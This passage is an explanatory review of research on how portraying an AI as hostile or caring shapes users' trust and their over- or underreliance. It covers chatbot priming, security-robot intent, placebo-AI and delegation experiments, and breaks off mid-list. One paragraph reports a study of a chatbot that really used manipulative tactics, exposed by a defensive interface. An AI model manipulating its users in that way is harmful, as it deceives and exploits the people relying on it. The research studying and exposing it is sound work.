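# How portraying AI as a villain or a guardian affects users' trust and reliance

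## Trust, reliance and what villain and guardian portrayals are

Descriptions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often attribute intentions to them. Films have portrayed machines that turn on their makers and machines that sacrifice themselves for people, and companies sell chatbots as companions. A villain framing is any description or persona that gives an AI hostile, deceptive or self-serving intentions, and a guardian framing is one that gives it caring, protective or self-sacrificing intentions. Research on how these framings affect users draws on organisational psychology, human factors (the study of how people work with machines such as autopilots) and, more recently, experiments with chatbots.

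Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), working with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, tested both framings on the same software in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they asked 310 people to talk with a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot cared about the user's well-being, another that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based program from the 1960s.

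A participant who is told that a chatbot is caring or manipulative should treat its advice quite differently if the description is true. Advice from someone who means to deceive deserves more checking, especially when the listener can't judge it independently. In the experiment, though, the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions carried no information about the program. An ideal user would have judged a given answer the same way under either one. Outside the laboratory, a portrayal usually falls somewhere between these two cases. It may hold some truth, but it often comes from someone who is selling something or telling a story.

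### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They distinguished this willingness from actually taking a risk. For example, an employee who distrusts a colleague may still cooperate because a powerful manager will punish any betrayal, and her cooperation will look like trust to an onlooker.

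Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following a system's advice or letting it act. Mayer and colleagues placed trust slightly closer to intention, but both accounts distinguish trust from behaviour.

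In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See described the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene after a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse was operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

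Overreliance on an AI that gives answers means accepting its output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model has overrelied on it, regardless of how much he says he trusts it.

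Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. When designers set a warning system's threshold without allowing for how rarely the danger occurs, most alarms turn out to be false, and operators learn to ignore them all. Their neglect is at least partly justified, but a villain framing could lead users to neglect a system that has made no mistakes.

Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds the capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. They added that trust can be more or less specific, attaching to one function or moment instead of the whole system. A portrayal such as "this AI cares about you" is very unspecific. It might happen to bring someone's general level of trust closer to what the system's capabilities justify, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

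### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for trusting someone to three. Ability is the person's skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much they want to do you good, apart from any profit to themselves. Integrity is their adherence to principles you find acceptable.

They give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A senior colleague with an excellent record and a reputation for honesty may have no attachment to this employee, who would then be unwise to admit mistakes to him. A kind colleague who does not understand the company could ruin the employee's career by telling the wrong person the wrong thing. The three grounds can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

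Lee and See matched these grounds to three kinds of information about a machine. Ability corresponds to performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds to process, meaning how it operates. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, meaning why its designers built it. They observed that people's willingness to credit a machine with good intentions often depends on whether anyone has told them what its designers intended. Villain and guardian portrayals tell people about a machine's intentions. "It cares about your well-being" claims benevolence, and "it will try to deceive you" denies both benevolence and integrity, but neither statement indicates how often the system is right.

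Calibration research, by contrast, has mostly dealt with ability. Lee and See defined calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. The earlier work surveyed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) suggests that experimenters have since tended to vary information about a system's accuracy, explanations of its outputs and expressions of uncertainty, all of which bear on whether an answer is correct. So the studies with the most careful measures of reliance have usually not examined motives, and conclusions about how portrayed motives affect reliance often have to be extrapolated from studies that measured something else.

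Benevolence may not be a meaningful idea when the trusted party is a machine, since Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party whom others perceive as acting with volition. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone. A pilot readily trusts an autopilot with her life because it performs a rigid function that she can easily verify. She would probably recoil if her commanders replaced her wingman with an autonomous drone, because she would have to believe that the drone would protect her in situations nobody had foreseen. On this account, people start to care about a machine's intentions when it has latitude and they cannot predict or check what it will do. A chatbot that gives open-ended advice seems closer to the drone than to the autopilot, although lives don't usually depend on it.

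The grounds for trust also influence one another. Lee and See described people inferring how a system must work from its designers' intent, and then how well it will perform from how it must work. Pataranutaporn and colleagues published ratings of their GPT-3 chatbot that show something similar, with a statement about its motives changing people's estimate of its ability. Participants who had heard that it was caring rated its effectiveness at giving mental-health advice at 4.52 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 among those who had heard that it was manipulative.

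Timing may add to the effect. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence takes time to build up. With a guardian framing, the user has already been given a judgment of the AI's goodwill before the first exchange.

### How a portrayal reaches the user

Portrayals reach users by at least four routes, and findings about one may not apply to the others. The simplest is a priming statement, a short description that users read once before they start, as in the MIT experiment. The system's behaviour can then confirm or gradually weaken the impression left by the statement.

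The system's persona and tone, on the other hand, come with every answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) isolated tone by having a warm version of a chatbot rewrite the chatbot's neutral answers, some correct and some incorrect. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!" and used emotional words and emojis, while the content stayed the same. Warmth here means how friendly and well-meaning an agent seems, not how competent it seems. It is weaker than a full guardian framing, which also promises protection. Evidence about warm chatbots therefore applies to guardian framings only to the extent that users infer goodwill from friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues list expressions of helpfulness and empathy among the features that influence how trustworthy a language model seems, which makes this plausible, but it is still an inference.

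A third route is stated social intent, meaning what a robot or its makers say the robot is trying to do for people or to them. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) described an autonomous security robot to 340 online participants. They varied whether its stated intent was benevolent or self-protective and how much authority it had to make decisions. Participants trusted the benevolent robot more. Stated intent differs little in practice from a priming statement, since participants learn of the intent from a description either way, but the content differs. Users can check a claim that a robot puts people's safety before its own against its later behavior, while calling a system "caring" commits it to much less. An earlier experiment, *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), varied the robot's reliability as well as its stated intent,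 so it tested both ability and benevolence.

The last route is culture, the beliefs about machines that users have already absorbed from films, news and society. Experimenters cannot randomly assign culture as they can a priming statement, so its effects are harder to isolate.

### Counting the two errors

Two rates describe how well a person relies on an AI whose answers someone can mark as right or wrong:

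overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Each rate has its own denominator. The number of wrong answers a user accepts is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong answers the user was shown.

In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. User A has heard that the assistant is a guardian, and user B has heard that it is a villain. Both see the same answers and must accept or reject each one.

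| | User A (guardian framing) | User B (villain framing) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Underreliance rate | 4/80 = 5% | 24/80 = 30% |
| Overreliance rate | 16/20 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |

User B's overreliance rate is half of User A's, but B's underreliance rate is six times as high. Which user is better off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If all errors are equally harmful, A does better, with 20 misjudged answers against B's 32, though a person who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also misjudge 20. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, A's errors do 4 + 16*k* units of harm and B's do 24 + 8*k*. These totals are equal when *k* is 2.5, and B does better when *k* is higher. For a question about drug doses *k* may be far higher than 2.5,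 and for help with a crossword it may be below 1, so neither framing is better in general, even if the error counts stay the same.

The table does not show whether B has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) or just less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong (a stricter acceptance threshold).

The two formulas follow what Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the traditional view of appropriate reliance. Starting from 729 search results, they found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and about ten of these took the traditional view. This view cannot distinguish following the AI from already agreeing with it. If A already knew 60 of those 76 right answers, the assistant was responsible for at most 16.

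About ten other studies therefore use a newer approach, in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. When the first answer and the advice disagree, the researchers check whether people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and whether they keep a right answer despite bad advice. The traditional rates are still the easiest way to compare framings, but they count advice as "accepted" even when the person would have given the same answer without it.

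Raees and Papangelis also found that 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. This imbalance matters for villain framings because an experimenter who measures only overreliance would see B's 40% against A's 80%, conclude that suspicion is an improvement, and miss the 24 good answers that B rejected.

### What a trust score leaves out

Most of what researchers know about portrayed motives comes from asking people how they feel. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured trust with a single item, "The agent is trustworthy", rated from 1 to 7. For the GPT-3 chatbot, the average was 5.13 among participants told it was caring, 4.59 among those told it had no motives, and 3.81 among those told it was manipulative. These ratings are good evidence that the descriptions changed participants' attitudes, but they don't show how well calibrated that trust was, meaning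 how closely it matched the chatbot's actual trustworthiness. All three groups used the same program, so their averages cannot all have been equally well calibrated, but the ratings don't show which group came closest. The researchers could not easily have found out, because advice about stress has no fixed correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that existing reliance metrics come mostly from tasks with such an answer, and that text from generative AI often has none.

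Trust scores also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a standard trust questionnaire with how often they followed an AI's recommendations. People who reported more trust followed the recommendations more often, but the correlation was .425, so trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice.

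Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may rely on a system for reasons unrelated to trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing fabricated facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. The paper suggests that this is because asking a human expert involves social barriers that asking a machine does not. If that is right, a villain framing could lower students' stated trust much further while hardly changing how much they use AI.

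Raees and Papangelis conclude that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, since a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Counting how often people accept the AI's answers is not enough either. User A accepts 92 answers and user B accepts 64, so their reliance differs, but calculating the two error rates requires knowing which answers were wrong.

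Behavioural records are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a conversation log preserves what the user typed next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. Ratings remain the natural way to measure trust as an attitude, and repeated ratings can track it over time. In the experiment for *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants rated their trust in the chatbot after every two interactions. But a change in these ratings does not show that people accept more or fewer wrong answers.

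Researchers hold three views of what villain and guardian framings do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues hold that the motives people expect an AI to have shape their trust in it and how they treat it. Others think that a system's performance and people's existing expectations matter more than such portrayals. They can cite *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), whose participants still expected a sham AI to help them after hearing that it would make them do worse. A third view is that the guardian portrayal is the greater risk, because users who feel cared for may stop checking the AI's answers and accept wrong ones.

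## The view that portrayed motives shape trust

Someone who can't check a piece of advice has good reason to ask why the adviser is giving it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that people judge chatbots the same way, so a short statement about a chatbot's motives can change how trustworthy, empathetic and competent it seems. Their MIT experiment is the best evidence for this view because they assigned the statements at random and used the same chatbot for every group. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the statements caused the difference.

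### Caring, manipulative or without motives

Of the 310 participants, 160 talked to the GPT-3 chatbot and 150 to ELIZA. Some raised their own problems, and others questioned the chatbot to see what it could do. Afterwards, participants reported which motive they thought it had. According to MIT News, most participants believed what they were told if they had heard that the chatbot was caring (88%) or had no motives (79%), but only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed it was.

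Ruby Liu, one of the lead researchers, suggested that a warning prompts people to form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they are given. Kloft and colleagues' participants may have discounted bad news in a similar way. They still expected a sham AI to help them after hearing that it would make them do worse.

The table gives average ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot from Pataranutaporn and colleagues' published data. The last two columns compare the caring and manipulative groups with the "no motives" group using *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The researchers did not report *d*, so the values here are calculated from their averages and standard deviations, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

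| Rating (1 to 7) | Caring | No motives | Manipulative | Effect of "caring" (*d*) | Effect of "manipulative" (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | +0.32 | −0.40 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | +0.61 | −0.13 |
| Effective at mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | +0.44 | −0.03 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 | +0.45 | −0.03 |

The gap between the caring and manipulative groups was large for trust (*d* of about 0.8), nearly as large for empathy (0.7) and medium for effectiveness (0.5). The guardian framing raised all four ratings, while the villain framing lowered trust and hardly changed the rest. Participants may have thought that a manipulative chatbot could still be effective, since manipulation takes skill. Many may also have disbelieved the warning, which would have shrunk its average effect.

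With a little over 50 people in each group, each *d* in these comparisons could be off by almost 0.4 in either direction. The baseline is also not quite neutral, because "it has no motives" is a claim about the chatbot and may have made it seem colder than no description would have.

The same statements made no detectable difference to ratings of ELIZA. Average trust was 1.83 among participants told it was caring and 2.02 among those told it was manipulative. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that motives matter more when the AI is more sophisticated. Alternatively, ELIZA may have performed too poorly for the statements to make a difference. Participants strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense (6.1 to 6.6 out of 7, compared with 2.6 to 2.9 for GPT-3), and they rated it near the bottom of almost every scale.

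That explains why the manipulative statement could not lower ELIZA's ratings much further, but not why the caring statement failed to raise them. A chatbot seems to need some minimum ability before a claim of goodwill has any effect. This would fit Mayer and colleagues' view that lacking any one ground for trust can undermine it.

The ELIZA result is also some evidence against a standard worry about such experiments, that participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. If participants had just been repeating the description, they would have rated a caring ELIZA above a manipulative one, and they didn't. This doesn't rule out the worry entirely, since going along with a flattering description is easier when the chatbot makes sense.

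The gaps are much wider when the researchers group participants by the motive they perceived, regardless of what they had heard beforehand. Participants who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative rated it 2.38 for trustworthiness and 2.13 for effectiveness, compared with 5.17 and 4.73 among those who thought it was caring. The paper's abstract leads with this comparison. However, participants reported the perceived motive after the conversation, so a frustrating chat may have led some to conclude that the chatbot had bad motives. The comparison by assigned statement is therefore a safer guide to cause and effect.

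### The feedback loop between belief and tone

A user's belief about a chatbot can also change the chatbot's behaviour. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that "to some extent, the AI is the AI of the beholder". A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so if a user has heard that the chatbot will try to deceive her and opens with a guarded or hostile message, the reply is cooler than it would be after a friendly one. She takes the coolness as confirmation and writes something colder still. After several rounds, the transcript seems to support the description she was given, even though the researchers picked it at random. A user who expects the chatbot to care could go through a similar cycle, with messages and replies becoming warmer.

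To look for this loop, Pataranutaporn and colleagues scored the sentiment of every message with two automatic tools, VADER and TextBlob, and checked whether it rose or fell over the conversation. Among participants who perceived the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative, both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies became more negative on both tools. The change was small. The users' VADER scores fell by about 0.002 per message, or roughly 0.1 over 50 messages, on a scale from −1 to +1. The trend accounted for less than 3% of the variation in their messages' sentiment.

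The evidence for an upward loop is weaker. Among participants who perceived the chatbot as caring, its messages became slightly more positive, a change that was significant on TextBlob and just short of significant on VADER. The users' own messages showed no trend on either tool. The trends therefore don't show the two sides making each other steadily warmer, though these users may have been friendly from the start, which would affect the replies without producing an upward trend. With ELIZA, which follows fixed rules, neither side's tone changed significantly among participants who perceived it as caring or as manipulative.

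This analysis again groups people by perceived motive, so a conversation that went wrong for some other reason could have made the user suspicious, rather than the reverse. Both could be true, and a loop would require influence in both directions, but the trends alone can't establish that the opening description started the loop.

If the loop is real, a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its motives, because its replies partly reflect the user's own tone. A first impression would also be harder to correct, because the user would be testing her belief against evidence it had helped to produce. Pataranutaporn and colleagues demonstrated the effect only over a short time and call for research on whether it lasts.

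### Stated intent and discretion in robots

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues studied portrayed motives in security robots, which can harm people more directly than a chatbot can. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, 320 participants watched a video of a robot checking visitors' access credentials. The robot let in visitors whose credentials it could verify and told the others to return to the security checkpoint. It also used a nonlethal device on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers. The researchers combined two levels of reliability with four stated intents, which made eight groups of about 40 people.

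The robot's reliability affected how much participants trusted it and how trustworthy they judged it to be. For stated intent, the paper's summary reports an effect only on judged trustworthiness. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the robot's portrayed motives affected participants' grounds for trust more clearly than their willingness to be vulnerable. This supports the view less strongly than the MIT ratings do, though a study with groups of 40 could easily miss a modest effect on trust.

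In their review of human–autonomy teaming, Lyons and colleagues report that an intent of self-sacrifice led to higher ratings of the robot's benevolence and integrity than the other intents did, and they call self-sacrifice perhaps the quintessential form of benevolence. If a robot would accept damage to protect a visitor, self-interest can't explain its help. Participants may have rated its integrity higher because they saw self-sacrifice as a principle the robot would follow even if it were damaged as a result.

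A robot probably cannot sacrifice anything in the sense that a person can. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge Lee and See's point that automation has no intentions of its own, so people who call it benevolent are describing its designers. Even then, the statement could be useful, because a visitor would learn from it what the designers had programmed the robot to prioritize.

In a 2024 experiment, Lyons and colleagues found that participants trusted a robot with benevolent intent more than a self-protective one. Intent also interacted with the robot's authority to make decisions, and the researchers concluded that intent may matter most when the robot can choose whether to act on it.

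Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, give the example of a rescue robot that finds a victim and announces that it wants to help. It then drives past because it is following a pre-programmed route and has no authority to leave it. The victim is unlikely to think well of the robot for its announcement.

The same reasoning applies before anything goes wrong. A robot without discretion will do the same thing whether its stated intent is kind or selfish, so the statement doesn't help a bystander predict its behaviour. As a robot gains authority, its behaviour depends more on the goal it is pursuing, and a true statement of that goal becomes more informative. This could also help explain why motives mattered for GPT-3 and not for ELIZA, since a language model's replies are much less predictable than those of a rule-based program. The comparison is loose, however, because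 ELIZA was also far less able.

The 660 participants in the two experiments reported how they felt about a machine in a video or a description. None of them encountered the robot in person, and most people never have to act on such feelings.

### Advisors that share a user's reasons

An AI that gives reasons for its advice reveals something like a motive, even if its makers haven't described one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people prefer an advisor that shares their reasons or one that shares their decisions. In the study, 121 people from the US and the UK completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors whose advice the researchers had fitted to each participant's answers.

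In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who ranks kindness above achievement, the advisors worked as follows:

- The fully matching advisor recommended the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The same-decision advisor also recommended the party, but because it would demonstrate competence and strengthen the participant's reputation.
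- The same-reasons advisor recommended staying home, and argued that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants picked the same-reasons advisor 40% of the time, the fully matching one 31% and the same-decision one 29%.

The fully matching and same-decision advisors recommended the same thing for different reasons, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasons. The gap between them was only 1.9 percentage points, well within chance, so the results do not establish that people care more about an advisor's values than about its verdict. The same-reasons advisor may have done best because it offered an alternative that participants had not considered, in terms they could accept. Park and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines, though they note that they did not measure whether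 anyone reconsidered a decision.

The researchers then asked participants which advisor, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting cases involved the same six situations, so the advisor's greater autonomy probably explains most of the rise from 12% to 38%.

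This partly fits Lyons's finding, since people became more cautious as the machine gained discretion. But participants who let an advisor act did not reliably prefer any one of them, even though their preferences should have been clearest in that case if motives matter most when a machine has discretion. They had to guess how the advisors would handle the new tasks from eight earlier replies, which may have made their preferences less clear. The choices were also all hypothetical, and the study tests the view about portrayed motives only indirectly, because sharing someone's values is different from wishing them well.

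### Experiments with newer chatbots

No one seems to have directly replicated the MIT experiment with a chatbot from 2025 or 2026. This gap is significant because chatbots have improved so much since GPT-3. If a chatbot must be capable for its portrayed motives to matter, their effect should be larger now. But most users now have their own experience with chatbots, so a one-off description might be less likely to change their minds.

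*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which has the closest recent result on a villain portrayal, tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Participants who used it rated their trust in the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 in the control group. This was the largest effect on any of the paper's trust measures (*d* = −0.84) and about twice the effect of the manipulative statement on trust in the MIT experiment. The paper suggests that participants did not necessarily think the chatbot was less competent. This matches the MIT experiment, where trust was lower but ratings of effectiveness were almost unchanged.

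In this case, though, the chatbot really was manipulative, so the lower trust was a response to evidence and was probably better calibrated than the control group's. The result supports the idea that perceived motives shape trust, but it doesn't show that an unsupported description would lower trust in a modern chatbot in the same way. After the researchers had debriefed everyone, those who had used the interface also showed a larger drop in the belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind (*d* of −0.32).

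On the guardian side, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* found across more than 2,000 exchanges that a chatbot's warmth affected how much people trusted it, even though nothing was said about its motives.

### From ratings to decisions

The main objection to this view is that nearly all the evidence for it consists of ratings and hypothetical choices. Neither the MIT experiment nor Lyons's robot experiments measured whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. MIT News warns that positive descriptions might lead users to follow incorrect advice, but the MIT experiment did not score advice as correct or incorrect. One of its few behavioural measures, the number of messages participants exchanged with the GPT-3 chatbot, showed no effect. The average was about the same (42 to 45) whatever participants had heard about the chatbot. The warning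 about the chatbot therefore lowered their trust without making them break off the conversation, although the half-hour session may have fixed its length.

Portrayed motives do seem to affect users' decisions in studies that measure those decisions. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 400 online participants played a game with a simulated drone. In each round, the drone had to choose between two locations, and participants could either let it decide or spend points to steer it themselves. High scorers had a chance at a $10 bonus, so a bad decision could hurt a participant's chance of winning it.

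The drones differed in capability, meaning how often they succeeded in bad weather, and in intention, which here meant their appetite for risk. Each drone picked the location with the highest expected utility, where the utility of gaining *o* points was

U(*o*) = (1 − e^(−α*o*)) / α

A negative α makes a drone seek risk and a positive α makes it avoid risk. The researchers used −0.2 and 0.8. In an invented example, one location offers an 80% chance of 2 points and another offers a 30% chance of 5 points. These options are worth about 0.80 and 0.37 to the cautious drone, so it picks the safer one. They are worth about 1.97 and 2.58 to the risk-taking drone, so it picks the gamble. Two equally capable drones could therefore choose differently, and a participant has to know what a drone is trying to achieve, as well as how good it is, to predict the outcome.

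Participants played five rounds of a searching task, then did mapping and firefighting tasks in which they could no longer see the results of their choices. Predicting whether they would hand over control in the new tasks required their estimates of the drone's capability and intention as well as their reported overall trust.

This shows that people use beliefs about intentions when something is at stake, but it only partly answers the objection. Participants inferred the drone's intention from its behaviour, not from a portrayal, and that intention was an appetite for risk rather than goodwill or malice. Xie and colleagues did vary one description. They told half the participants that another person would control the drone and the other half that a robot would, although the same software made the choices in both cases. Participants who thought they were playing with a person reported significantly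 more trust, but they did not consistently delegate more. The description therefore changed reported trust without reliably changing behaviour, as the objection would predict.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the evidence needed for the reply, because it used a description of an AI and measured behaviour. The 149 Indian and American participants wrote short texts with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers had made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey. Most of the suggestions participants later received were neutral with respect to those values.

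Participants who saw the chart before anything else about values took 24% of their text from the AI, compared with 36% in the group that saw no chart. Two other groups answered the survey before they saw the AI's values, and they also used less AI text, but not significantly less. If a clash of values caused the drop, one would expect it to be largest in the group whose chart showed the AI's answers beside their own, but it wasn't. However, participants whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text. The evidence for the one significant drop is a little weaker than it looks, because the test appears to count each person's two texts as independent observations.

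So a description of what an AI values can change how much of its output people use, which is evidence against the claim that these effects exist only on questionnaires. But Gao and colleagues described the AI's opinions on subjects such as religion and family, and did not portray it as caring or hostile towards the user. Their measure also cannot distinguish good reliance from bad. A participant describing her favourite festival could have lowered her share of AI text by the same amount whether she rejected bland suggestions and wrote something more personal, or rejected useful ones out of a general wariness.

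## The view that performance and prior expectations outweigh portrayed motives

Some researchers think that users' prior expectations and an AI system's performance usually matter more than a few sentences about its character or motives. Most people who open a chatbot already have some idea of what AI can do, and within a few minutes they can see how well this one performs. In the first security-robot experiment by Lyons and colleagues, for instance, reliability affected trust more clearly than stated intent did.

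Prior expectations and observed performance can also conflict, as when someone expects a machine to be competent and then watches it fail. The experiments below differ on which matters more.

### A sham AI described as harmful

A placebo effect in medicine is an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to work. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, looked for a similar effect in people who believed an AI was helping them. Participants unscrambled letters into English words. The researchers told some of them that an AI would adapt the difficulty of the puzzles, in one version by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. There was no AI, and the difficulty did not adapt to the participants.

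In the second of two experiments, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI. In the first experiment, which compared separate groups totalling 255 people, expectations rose among those told that the AI would respond to their errors, but not significantly among those told about the webcam.

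In the second experiment, doing the puzzles lowered people's average rating of their own performance from 4.29 to 2.95 on a seven-point scale. The drop was about the same with and without the supposed AI, so people still credited the AI with an advantage. They could tell that the puzzles were hard, but it was much less obvious what the AI was contributing.

Kosch and colleagues compared an AI with no AI, so they couldn't tell whether people responded to the encouraging description or just to the mention of AI. Kloft and colleagues separated the two by adding a discouraging description. They told 31 participants that a system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and called it cutting-edge, reliable and safe. They told another 33 that it had worsened performance and raised stress, and called it untested, unreliable and risky.

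Everyone then did the same task, pressing a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI measure their stress and adjust the pace. Each person did 200 trials with the AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive", but the pace was random throughout.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Averaged over estimates from before and after the task, participants put their score at about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. Their actual performance barely differed, at 90.1% correct with the AI on and 89.4% with it off, and they responded about 7 milliseconds faster with it on. Kloft and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. In the model, evidence built up faster when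 people thought the AI was on, whichever description they had read.

Kloft and colleagues conclude that expectations of AI are robust to negative descriptions. That seems right in that the group given a negative description stayed optimistic, but the experiment was too small to show that the description had no effect. In their statistical model, the negative group rated overall performance about half a point lower than the positive group on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from a full point lower to slightly higher. The negative group also gave lower average ratings on all eight items of a questionnaire about the task and the system, though only one difference passed the researchers' threshold.

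The researchers then ran an online study to check whether people had only skimmed the negative description. They recruited 95 people and analysed data from 90, all of whom received it. About half had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. The others answered the same questions but could continue even if they answered incorrectly.

| Expectation after reading the negative description | No enforced check | Enforced check |
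|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with the AI (4 = no difference) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed with the AI (50 = no difference) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers with the AI, out of 200 | 20 | 3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Inattention therefore explains part of the optimism. People who had to understand the description expected less from the AI and no longer expected it to make them more accurate, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall. One participant reasoned that the AI would be "programmed to do the task, and I am not". Kloft and colleagues suggest that an assistant that worsens performance doesn't fit people's idea of what AI is for.

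It is less clear how far this applies to villain framings. The negative description called the system unreliable and risky, but it did not attribute bad intentions to the system or its makers. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it denied the system's ability but did not address its benevolence. The main outcome was also expected performance rather than trust, and the sham AI gave no advice that participants could accept or reject.

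People could similarly resist a claim that AI is malicious, as they resisted the manipulative description in the MIT experiment. But that description still lowered trust without lowering ratings of effectiveness much, so people may still believe that AI is capable even when they doubt its goodwill.

### The same agent under different metaphors

Designers often describe an AI by comparing it to a kind of person. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of these comparisons, using two theories that make opposite predictions.

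Assimilation theory holds that people see an experience as closer to what they expected than it really was, so an average assistant will seem good to someone who expected a good one. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so the same assistant will seem poor to someone who was promised an excellent one.

Suppose someone with no expectations would rate an assistant's service 4 out of 5, while one user expects a 2 and another expects a 4. Under assimilation, each judgement moves from the experience towards the expectation. If it moves halfway, the first user rates the assistant 3 and the second rates it 4. Under contrast, the judgement moves away from the expectation. If it moves the same distance, the first user rates the assistant 5 and the second still rates it 4. A modest description that lowers expectations therefore lowers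 the assistant's rating under assimilation and raises it under contrast.

Khadpe and colleagues asked participants to plan a trip from Montreal by chatting with what they thought was an AI. The replies actually came from five customer-support workers, who did not know which description each participant had seen. The main experiment had 140 participants, and a follow-up recruited another 120. In the main experiment, the researchers told participants that the bot was modelled on one of four characters, or gave no comparison:

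- a "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm)
- a "shrewd travel executive" (competent and cold)
- a "toddler" (incompetent and warm)
- an "inexperienced teenager" (incompetent and cold)

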